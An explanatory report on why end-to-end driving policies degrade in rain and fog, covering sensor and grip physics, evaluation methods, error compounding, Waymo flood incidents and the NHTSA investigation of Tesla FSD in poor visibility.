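# Driving policies in rain and fog: why they fail, and whether they can adapt from a few trajectories

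## Driving policies, bad weather and the ways to adapt

An end-to-end driving policy is a model trained as one system to map sensor input to a planned path or control commands. The input usually consists of camera images, sometimes with lidar (laser range measurements), plus the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left". Some policies output steering, throttle and brake directly. Others output a path as a series of points for the car to pass over in the next few seconds, which a controller then follows. Most of these policies learn mainly from clear-weather driving, and they can drive worse in rain, fog or snow.

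In the older design, a perception module finds lane markings, pedestrians and other vehicles, a prediction module estimates where the road users will move, and a planning module chooses a path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-offs between this design and end-to-end driving. Each module has a clear target, so engineers can test it alone and trace a bad decision back to an error such as a missed pedestrian. But a detector can improve on its own benchmark without helping the planner, and information from the camera image may never reach the module that needs it. End-to-end training avoids these problems by adjusting every part toward the final plan, but it makes failures harder to locate. The two designs also overlap. UniAD, an influential model from 2023, still detects objects, builds a map and forecasts motion inside its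 network, but it counts as end-to-end because its designers organised all of those steps around the plan.

The usual way to train such a policy is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what a human or expert driver did in recorded situations. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple version from the chip maker NVIDIA. The team recorded video from three cameras behind a windshield, along with the driver's steering. In training, a neural network takes one frame and outputs a steering command. A program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the command for that frame closer to the driver's. The team used frames from about 72 hours of driving.

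Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, write the procedure as a formula:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i, c_i, \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is a camera image, $c_i$ a route command, $a_i$ the expert's action at that moment, and $F$ the network with weights $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's action is from the expert's, typically as a squared difference, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum. The sum has no term for crashes and covers only situations in the recordings.

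That gap causes trouble even in good weather. Human drivers rarely wander out of their lane, so recordings contain few examples of returning to it, and Bojarski and colleagues warn that a network trained only on human driving will slowly drift off the road. They added shifted and rotated images that imitate a car out of position, each paired with steering that would bring it back within two seconds. Codevilla and colleagues, working in simulation, used a program as their expert driver and injected noise into a tenth of the data to get examples of recovery.

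Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to imitation. The policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and training changes its weights to increase the reward. Trial and error on a public road endangers people, so researchers rely on simulators such as CARLA, which is open-source and has configurable weather and traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys the use of CARLA.

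A newer group of policies starts from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs driving actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a VLA as a VLM that processes the input and an action head that turns the result into driving actions. The head may write a command in words or produce numbers such as steering angles or points on a path. In some systems one model does everything. In others, which they call dual-system, the VLM reasons slowly and a separate planner works out the path.

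A developer can tell a VLM about bad weather by writing "the road is wet" into its prompt, while a plain camera-to-steering network has no text input. Hu and colleagues also expect these models' broad pretraining to help in unfamiliar conditions. Guan and colleagues are more guarded, warning that a model's explanation can disagree with the action it outputs and that its language may connect only weakly to distances on the road.

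### The same junction in fog

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. For example, suppose a policy has learned lane changes from sunny recordings. Its car is in the centre lane of a wide road and must reach the leftmost lane before a highway junction to make its turn. *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) includes this manoeuvre in its tests.

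Now the same car comes to the same junction in fog. The lanes are the same and the car still has to move left, but the images are paler, the markings ahead fade sooner, and a vehicle coming up in the left lane appears late or not at all. If the road is wet, the car also needs more room to brake. *VLM-CASE* (2026) treats this combined loss of information and physical capability as a main obstacle to driving outside fair weather. The policy's weights were fitted to sunny images, and the training formula did not constrain its output on foggy ones, so the car might change lanes late, suddenly, or perfectly well.

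Keeping the junction the same matters when testing the effect of rain. *The Constant Eye* (2026) points out that rainy recordings often come from different places than clear ones, so a policy may fail on them because of an unfamiliar road layout rather than the rain. Its benchmark keeps the layout almost fixed and changes the look of the scene with an image generator. This isolates the part of the problem that comes from the camera images, but leaves out tyre grip.

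A policy's own mistakes can also cause a shift. Once the car strays from the expert's line, it is in positions that are rare in the training data, where the policy's next output is likely to be worse. In fog the two effects compound each other, because a poor image causes a small steering error, which puts the car in a position the recordings don't cover.

Driving policies can be trained in bad weather as well as in sunshine. Bojarski and colleagues collected driving data in fog, snow and rain, by day and by night, and Codevilla and colleagues included heavy rain in their simulated training weather. In practice, developers can record only a limited amount of bad weather, and they need a way to handle the kinds that nobody recorded.

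### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop evaluation scores planned paths on recorded human drives. The policy receives a recorded image and plans a path, but the next image comes from the recording regardless of the plan. The two common scores are the L2 error, which is the distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one, and the collision rate, which in open loop is the share of planned paths that overlap another road user. In closed-loop evaluation the policy drives, usually in a simulator, so each action changes the next image it receives. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that some published models have been tested only in open loop.

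A policy can plan paths close to the recorded ones and still drive out of its lane. Suppose it plans at 50 km/h, about 13.9 metres per second, and its only error is that every path points one degree too far left. After one, two and three seconds, the planned path is 0.24, 0.48 and 0.73 metres from the recorded one, an average L2 error of about 0.48 metres. That compares well with the averages of 0.46 to 1.03 metres that Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured for UniAD in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, depending on how much information about the car's own motion they gave it. But if the policy drives the car and keeps pointing one degree left of the lane in every new frame, a car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line after about three and a half seconds.

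The general reason, according to Codevilla and colleagues, is that errors that vary at random make a car weave slightly, while a steady bias in one direction makes it crash. They also compared two trained models with similar prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Among the better-scoring half of their models, the absolute correlation between squared steering error on ordinary front-camera recordings and the rate of completed trips was only 0.39. This work dates from 2018 and was done almost entirely in simulation, but *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls it unclear whether current offline scores reflect driving on the road.

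A policy whose output barely depends on its cameras can appear unaffected by fog in tests. When Li and colleagues fed blank images to VAD, a planner that in their test also received the car's own speed, its planned paths hardly got worse by the usual scores. Nearly three quarters of the data they used shows a car going straight, where keeping the current speed and direction is mostly enough to score well.

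Closed-loop evaluation can catch such failures, but the simulator has to generate the images and, in most set-ups, the behaviour of the other drivers, and either can differ from a real street. Some benchmarks therefore combine recorded traffic with simulation. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the simulator generates the images for the car under test. The traffic is realistic, but the other vehicles don't brake when the tested car cuts in, which seriously limits lane-change tests.

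### What a developer can change

There are five broad responses to a change in weather. They differ mainly in whether the model's weights change and who has to supply the knowledge of how to drive in the new conditions.

| Response | What changes | What data it needs | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All or many of the weights | Driving recorded or simulated in bad weather, with the right action for each situation | Before the car goes into use |
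| Test-time weight updates | Some of the weights | Unlabelled sensor input from the current drive | During the drive |
| Text descriptions | The prompt, or image features that a method shifts toward a written description | A description of the weather, but no recordings of it | Before or during the drive |
| Retrieved examples | The prompt | A store of past situations paired with good actions | Before a decision |
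| Rewards in the prompt | The prompt | The model's own past decisions and a score for each | Between one decision and the next |

Retraining includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of new data. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on a real car, which drove a full route three times in each condition: raindrops or mud on the windshield, glare, and wet roads. Most work in this area uses only recordings or a simulator.

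Test-time adaptation updates the driving model's weights while the car drives. Nobody labels the correct steering for each foggy frame, so the method has to find a training signal in the unlabelled input. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies test-time adaptation to several end-to-end models, with fog and snow among the image corruptions.

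The remaining responses are forms of prompt-driven adaptation, which changes a model's behaviour through its text input or through features derived from a text description. It was first used in perception. PØDA, which Khurram and colleagues cite as a forerunner, adapts a model that labels the parts of an image to a new condition without using any pictures of that condition. A developer supplies a phrase such as "sandstorm", and the method learns to shift the features of ordinary images towards that phrase.

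Retrieved examples rely on in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in its input, without a weight update. A program might search a store of past drives for scenes like the current one and copy them into the prompt, each with the action a good driver took. This helps in fog only if the store includes drives by someone who drove well in fog. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) doesn't need an expert driver, because a rule scores the model's decisions. The prompt contains the model's own past actions and the rewards they earned, which the system keeps in a list called the experience buffer.

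### Two claims about adaptation

Khurram and colleagues consider retraining for every new condition expensive and impractical, and propose ICRL instead. Their argument depends on two claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that an agent that has learned to drive only in clear weather and light traffic can adapt to bad weather and dense traffic without retraining, using a few of its own trajectories and no expert to select or correct them. A trajectory here is a recorded sequence of situations, actions and, where given, rewards. It is hard to tell what caused any improvement, because the prompt also describes the weather in words, for instance that the roads are "a little wet", and a large language model may already associate wet roads with gentler driving from its general training. Showing that the trajectories helped requires a comparison in which only the trajectories differ.

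Their driver is also only loosely "end-to-end". It is a large language model that works mainly from a text description of the road, the traffic and the weather. It picks one of five actions (accelerate, decelerate, hold speed, change lane left or change lane right), and a separate planner supplies the path. Because the model receives information about fog mostly as text, success in that setting would be weak evidence about a policy that has to find lane markings in a washed-out image.

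The other claim is that a simulator can show the adapted policy to be safer. A simulator can certainly show that one policy outscores another under its own rules. The higher score means safer driving only if simulated fog hides what real fog hides and simulated wet roads lengthen braking distances about as much as real ones do. The test also needs enough drives, since a single run through a junction can go well by luck.

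## What rain and fog do to sensors and to the road

Weather affects a driving policy by changing both the signals that reach the car's sensors and how the car moves when it brakes or steers. A camera, a lidar and a radar each lose different information in the same fog, while a slippery road affects every car, whatever its sensors.

### Cameras

Fog consists of water droplets, most of them between a few thousandths and a few hundredths of a millimetre wide. They scatter part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, so the object dims. They also scatter daylight from all around into the camera, which lays a grey veil over the picture. In uniform fog by day, an object at distance $d$ has the apparent brightness

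$$I(d) = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $J$ is the object's brightness from close up, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $\beta$ is the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly the fog removes light per metre. The contrast $C$ is the difference in brightness between the object and the fog behind it, divided by the brightness of the fog. Putting the formula for $I(d)$ into that definition gives

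$$C = \frac{|I(d) - A|}{A} = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast from close up. Meteorologists call this Koschmieder's law. It also links $\beta$ to the visibility in a weather report, which is the distance at which a black object's contrast drops to a threshold, often 2%. For a visibility of 50 metres, $e^{-50\beta} = 0.02$, so $\beta$ is about 0.078 per metre. At 40 metres about 4% of the contrast is left, and every nine metres of this fog halves it again. The choice of threshold matters: with 5%, which is also common, the same "50 metres" means thinner fog, and about 9% remains at 40 metres.

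The difference in brightness between a lane marking and the asphalt beside it shrinks by the same factor. Software can amplify this difference back to its normal size, but that also amplifies the camera's noise. Headlights make the problem worse at night because their light passes through the fog on the way out and back, and the nearest droplets scatter some of it straight into the camera.

Rain usually reduces contrast less than dense fog does, because it has far fewer drops. But some of the water lands on the camera. A drop on the lens bends light from a wide part of the scene into a blurred patch that stays in place while the scene moves behind it. Dirt on the lens blocks the view. Wipers help only cameras behind the part of the windshield they sweep. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), a blog post from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes an automated cleaning system with heating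 elements that keeps the company's sensors clear.

A film of water on asphalt fills in the rough surface and turns it into a poor mirror. A camera 1.5 metres above the road views a patch 40 metres ahead at an angle of about two degrees to the surface, where still water reflects roughly four fifths of the light that falls on it. The camera then records reflections of the sky, brake lights and headlights where it would normally record asphalt and paint. A low sun reflected in the road can also saturate part of the image, leaving the pixels there at their maximum value with no detail.

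### Lidar and radar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and works out distances from the time each one takes to return. The light has to pass through the fog twice, so the signal is weaker than in clear air by a factor of

$$e^{-2\beta d}$$

This loss comes on top of the signal's ordinary weakening with distance. If $\beta$ were the same for the laser as for visible light, about 0.2% of the clear-air signal would return from an object 40 metres away in the 50-metre fog. The true figure depends on the laser's wavelength and the size of the droplets. Still, because the loss grows exponentially with distance, it is hard to overcome fog with a stronger laser. Doubling the power in this example would add less than 4.5 metres of range.

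The loss also grows very unevenly as fog thickens. The table gives the results of both formulas for an object 40 metres away, using the 2% threshold and the same $\beta$ for camera and laser.

| Visibility | Camera contrast left | Lidar signal left |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 59% | 35% |
| 150 m | 35% | 12% |
| 50 m | 4% | 0.2% |

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six object detectors that combine cameras and lidar, using simulated fog at these three visibilities. The detectors performed about equally well at 300 and 150 metres, but much worse at 50. This fits the table, but it doesn't confirm that the formulas hold on a real road, because a program computed the fog and added it to existing recordings.

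Lidar can also produce a cloud of points in empty air, because droplets and snowflakes near the sensor reflect some of its light straight back. They are so close that this reflection can be stronger than the one from a distant car. A filter can delete these points, but a strict filter may also delete a few faint points that belong to a pedestrian. A wet road reflects much of the laser light forward, away from the sensor, so the lidar records fewer points from the road surface than when it is dry.

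Snow covers the road itself. Liu and colleagues also tested four models that use camera and lidar data to draw lane boundaries, road edges and pedestrian crossings. A car needs this information to change lanes. The models scored 62 to 74 out of 100 for accuracy on the original recordings, but only 19 to 24 in simulated snow.

Combining sensors helps most when only one of them fails. In the same tests, losing some camera views or some lidar echoes had little effect on object detection, but losing both at once made detection substantially worse. Fog degrades the camera and the lidar together, so neither can fully make up for the other.

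Radar works much better in rain and fog. Automotive radar usually sends radio waves about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so fog scatters them only slightly. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and weaken the signal more, though radar normally keeps a useful range in rain. It also measures how fast an object is approaching from the shift in the echo's frequency.

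Radar gives a coarse picture because its wavelength is long. The narrowest beam an antenna can form has an angular width roughly equal to the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna ten centimetres wide, that is about 0.04 radians, or a little over two degrees, so the beam is two metres wide at 50 metres and four metres wide at 100. Four metres is wider than a lane, so a simple radar may not be able to tell which lane a distant car is in. It also cannot detect painted lines. In the foggy lane change, radar could detect the vehicle coming up on the left, but the car would still need another way to find the edge of its lane.

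### Grip

A wet or icy road would make driving harder even if every sensor worked perfectly. The friction coefficient $\mu$ describes how much force the tyres can pass to the road compared with the car's weight. A car braking as hard as its tyres allow must use up its kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, against a friction force of $\mu m g$. The mass cancels, which leaves a braking distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

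where $v$ is the speed and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 13.9 metres per second, or 50 km/h, the distance is about 14 metres for a friction coefficient of 0.7, a plausible value for good asphalt, and about 25 metres for 0.4, which suits a slippery wet road. At the point where the car with good grip has stopped, the other one is still moving at about 33 km/h. To stop within the same 14 metres on the slippery road, it would have to start braking from 38 km/h.

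These distances don't include how far the car travels before the brakes act. If detecting the obstacle and reacting take one second, the car travels another 13.9 metres, and the totals become 28 and 39 metres. In the 50-metre fog, an obstacle keeps about 11% of its contrast at 28 metres but only about 5% at 39 metres. Fog and poor grip therefore make each other more dangerous, because on the slippery road the car has to recognise the obstacle from farther away, where its image is fainter.

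Friction also limits steering. A car swerving at the limit of its grip, first one way and then the other, needs at least roughly 1.4 seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways, about one lane, at a friction coefficient of 0.7, and 1.9 seconds at 0.4. An ordinary lane change is far gentler and works on both roads. Normal braking, at about 3 metres per second squared, also stays within the grip of the wet road in this example. Reduced grip matters in emergencies, and on snow and ice it can affect everyday driving too.

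Roboticists usually describe the effects on sensors and on the road with two probabilities. The car and its surroundings are in a state $s$, which includes every position and speed. The sensors produce an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s)$. The policy chooses an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Fog and heavy rain change $O$, so the same street produces a different image. Heavy rain also changes $T$, as does black ice, which makes the car take longer to stop under the same brake pressure but may hardly change the image.

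Correcting for poor visibility doesn't necessarily correct for reduced grip, or vice versa. Even if software removed the rain perfectly from every image, a policy that had learned emergency braking on dry roads might have a clear view of a stopped truck, begin braking 14 metres away and hit it at 33 km/h. A policy that always leaves extra room on wet roads could still hit the truck if it doesn't detect it. A policy can learn to associate a shiny road with longer braking distances, but only if its training included wet roads where the car took longer to stop, or drivers who allowed for the extra distance.

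### Flooded streets

The clearest recent failures on public roads involved standing water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was hurt.

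Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that, according to the filing, tended to slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. This didn't improve the cars' ability to judge water, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

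The car in this incident detected the water but didn't stop for it, so poor visibility doesn't explain the failure. Standing water is hard to respond to because its surface gives little sign of its depth, and a driver can lose control completely on a flooded road. Stopping for every puddle also causes trouble. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo had overcompensated for older software that stopped in traffic at small puddles. That is a local news site's guess, but any threshold for stopping has to balance the risk of entering deep water against the risk of stopping unnecessarily.

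A month later, with the new restrictions in place, another empty Waymo entered a flooded road in Atlanta and sat there for about an hour. Waymo said the rain flooded roads before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory (Quartz, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Waymo uses these notices, among other signals, to prepare its fleet, so the fleet was less protected when the flooding came first.

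Six months before the San Antonio incident, Waymo published an account of all-weather driving, which said that its system "successfully navigates rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures" and described how the company was preparing for snow. Its cars combine cameras, radar and lidar. They distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjust speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower traction. Waymo is therefore claiming to deal with changes in both $O$ and $T$.

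Waymo says it validates its cars by driving on public roads, testing on closed courses, including for loss of traction on ice, and running large-scale simulations. It had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including in Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, compared with the more than 100 million driverless miles it cites for its whole service. The post doesn't give crash rates by type of weather or the standard a car must meet before it may carry passengers in snow, and it doesn't mention flooded roads. A car may well drive properly in falling rain and still misjudge the water left on the road, so the floods don't refute Waymo's claim about rain. They do show that an "all-weather" car must also handle the road conditions that bad weather leaves behind.

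### Keeping the cars off the road

An operator can also choose not to drive in bad weather. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive. Waymo says in its post that it sets guidelines for when its cars operate, based on local conditions. Landymore reports in *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again* that the company stopped rides in the San Francisco Bay Area on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning. In May 2026 it paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin.

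Two pauses in November 2026 show how much timing matters. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., in the middle of a storm. By then, one car had blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco and another had been disabled on a flooded boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Service resumed the next morning, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* ("Thanksgiving storm approaches, Waymo suspends Bay Area service"), a Chinese-language report based on the San Francisco Chronicle.

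The following week, Waymo stopped service before the rain came. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, with the company citing forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo promised a gradual return as the weather improved but gave no date. The company was still testing its cars in snow, although it had opened in Denver in September. It had withdrawn from freeways in mid-November after incidents with construction zones and emergency vehicles, not because of weather.

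Pausing service works even if nobody knows how to make the policy drive better, and it protects against both weakened sensors and poor grip. But it depends on a good forecast, and it leaves riders without a car when walking or cycling is least pleasant. Also, if the fleet stays in the depot during the worst storms, a low crash count in bad weather is weak evidence of how the cars would have handled them.

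### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. Waymo owns its fleet and can call it in before a storm, but Tesla's customers decide when to drive, so their safety in fog depends largely on whether they notice the danger or get a warning in time.

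NHTSA has been investigating that warning since October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. These conditions included glare and "airborne obscurants", such as fog and dust. Tesla's material also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

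Tesla's own analysis found that a newer version of the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company said that a "direct photon-counting" method had eliminated the camera's trouble with glare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the test results behind that claim and for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The investigation mostly excludes ordinary rain, because NHTSA limits it to conditions that the car can't clear and notes in a footnote that wipers may clear general rain.

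The case was still open when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it in October. In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of customers. In the release notes, published in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises that FSD will handle speed better in bad weather and better avoid deep standing water, but the notes include no weather tests to support these claims.

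### What the road record leaves open about end-to-end policies

The Waymo recall filing lists the whole automated driving system as the faulty component and gives no cause, so the decision to drive on could have come from a learned planner, a hand-written rule or the way the two interact. The recall therefore can't show that end-to-end policies fail in rain and fog. Waymo also combines its driving software with maps and operating rules that most of the research models lack.

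Tesla's software is closer to the subject of this report, since the company calls version 15 an "end-to-end driving network". But NHTSA's investigation covers every version of FSD back to the early test releases, which may differ in design, and the agency is still asking Tesla which version each crashed car was running. The alleged defect is a failure to notice poor visibility and warn the driver. This failure would matter just as much in a car with separate perception and planning modules, because both designs depend on usable images.

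The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate. NHTSA suspects there were more, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for them. Comparing FSD in fog with FSD in clear air, or with human drivers in the same fog, would also require the distance driven in each condition. The July letter requests monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather.

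## How degraded input becomes a dangerous manoeuvre

Fog can lead a driving policy into a dangerous manoeuvre through a chain of errors. It changes the numbers the policy computes from the camera image. The policy then misses a vehicle or misjudges its position, and plans a path that would suit a different scene. Following this path takes the car into a position unfamiliar to the policy, where another error becomes more likely.

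### One error at the foggy junction

The car from the earlier example has to move into the left lane before a highway junction, while another vehicle approaches from behind in that lane. A neural network turns the rear camera's image into features, which are numbers that represent patterns such as an edge, a wheel or a pair of headlights. The network's later layers were trained on the range of values that clear images produce. Fog makes edges fainter, which shrinks some of these values, and makes the whole image greyer, which shifts others. The later layers still process them with the same weights.

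A detector usually turns its evidence for an object into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $z$ is the network's total evidence that the object is there. If fog lowers $z$ from 2 to −1, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.27, and a system that ignores everything below 0.3 misses the vehicle. UniAD passes features to its planner rather than a list of objects, so a weakly detected vehicle may still influence the path. According to *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, dense fog flattens the model's scores and makes it less certain. But a model can also be confident about an object that isn't there.

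The policy may also detect the vehicle but misjudge its distance. Suppose the car drives at 50 km/h and the other vehicle at 70 km/h, so the gap closes by 5.6 metres per second. The time to conflict is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. With the vehicle 20 metres behind, it would be 3.6 seconds if the car were already in the left lane. If the policy places the vehicle 35 metres behind, the estimate rises to 6.3 seconds. A lane change takes around four seconds, so an error of 15 metres can lead the policy to change lanes when it should wait.

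The policy starts to change lanes. Halfway across, the other vehicle is close enough to show up clearly, and the policy plans a sharp turn back. The car is now over a lane marking, at an angle to the road, in fog. Recordings contain few examples of how to get out of this position.

An error at one stage doesn't always carry through to the next, and a planning error can arise even when detection is correct. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) reports both in the CARLA simulator, using unusual scenes rather than bad weather. TransFuser++, a policy that combines a camera with lidar, often misjudged the orientation of a badly parked car, predicting the one that parked cars have in CARLA's standard scenes, but sometimes steered around it anyway. On a blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed and crashed.

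### How errors add up over a drive

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly such a chain can end in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They treat a drive as $T$ decisions in a row, each followed by a cost between 0 and 1. The learner imitates an expert, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert's own driving leads to. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, then

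$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

Until its first mistake, the learner meets only situations that the expert also meets, and it rarely errs in those. After the mistake it may be in an unfamiliar situation, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can affect up to $T$ steps after it, so the worst-case total cost grows with $T^2$.

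For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, out of a maximum of 100. At four decisions per second, this drive would last 25 seconds. The learner would complete about 90% of such drives without a mistake. Even if every first mistake ruined the rest of the drive, the average extra cost would be about 5, half the bound.

The result improves if training also covers the situations that the learner gets itself into, with the expert's correct action for each. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed that, apart from terms that shrink with more training, the bound then becomes

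$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,\varepsilon T$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake adds no more than one step's cost, $u$ is 1 and the extra cost is at most $\varepsilon T = 0.1$, a hundredth of the earlier figure. This assumption holds for a slight drift within the lane but not for a swerve into a truck, which no expert can undo. For such a swerve, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to $\varepsilon T^2$.

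Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't predict how often a real car will crash. The error rate must also be measured in the conditions where the bound is applied. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 measured in sunshine gives no bound for fog, where the policy may make mistakes even on the expert's own path. If fog raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.005, the first bound would rise from 10 to 50. The shifted camera images that Bojarski and colleagues added to their training data follow the same idea as the second bound. However, they cover only the displacements that the team chose, and only in the weather of the original recordings.

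Even without added fog, a driving policy can stray much further from a recorded path when it controls the car than its open-loop error suggests. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used drives from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. It rebuilt the scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many small coloured blobs so that a program can generate the camera image from a new position. In open loop, where a policy predicts a path but doesn't control the car, UniAD and two other policies predicted the recorded path about as accurately from the rebuilt images as from the real ones. When UniAD drove, its distance from the recorded path became much larger than its open-loop error, and the gap widened the further ahead it was measured.

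The comparison supports compounding error as the explanation, since poor image quality can't easily explain the gap. But the image-quality check covers only images near the recorded route, and rebuilt scenes can look wrong once a car strays far from it. Distance from the recorded position is also an imperfect sign of danger, because a car that safely drives more slowly than the human did will fall behind that position.

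Other scores from the same simulator suggest serious problems, however. On 70 scenes like those in its training data, UniAD completed 39% of the route on average and scored 57 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, but 99 for comfort. Completion was low partly because a run ends when the car crashes, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded path. A simple policy without a camera scored 80 for avoiding collisions but completed only 13% of the route. Lin and colleagues add that planning more often, over a shorter distance, doesn't necessarily close the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance.

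### Two measurements of UniAD in fog

Two studies report very different effects of fog on UniAD's collision rate. Fog more than quadruples the rate in *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) but hardly changes it before any adaptation in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. Both studies used open-loop evaluation on nuScenes, added the fog to existing images with a program, and averaged collision rates over planned paths of one, two and three seconds.

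| | Liao and colleagues | *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Program "imgaug" plus a grey layer, average of three strengths | Program "imagecorruptions", strength 5 of 5 |
| Collision rate, clear to fog | 0.13% to 0.56% | 0.29% to 0.32% |
| Collision rate, clear to snow | 0.13% to 0.69% | 0.29% to 0.97% |
| L2 error, clear to fog | 0.66 m to 0.81 m | 0.94 m to 1.03 m |

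The results already differ in clear weather, so fog can't be the whole explanation. One possible cause is scoring, since some evaluations take the error at exactly three seconds while others average it over all points up to three seconds, which gives a lower figure. The teams may also have used different versions of the model or given it different inputs. Tests by Li and colleagues showed that information about the car's own motion strongly affects UniAD's L2 error.

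Motion data could also make a policy look resistant to fog, much as VAD seemed almost unaffected by blank images. The version of UniAD with the small increase receives motion data. Liao and colleagues list cameras as UniAD's only input, but their list has no column for motion data, so we can't tell from it whether their version received any.

The two fogs also differ. Strength 5 in one program has no fixed relation to strength 5 in the other, and neither corresponds to a visibility in metres. Liao and colleagues also blended in a grey layer of 10%, 30% or 50%. Averaging over three strengths should make their fog milder than its strongest setting, so this can't explain their larger effect. Neither program uses each object's distance, so both spread haze over near and far objects alike, unlike real fog.

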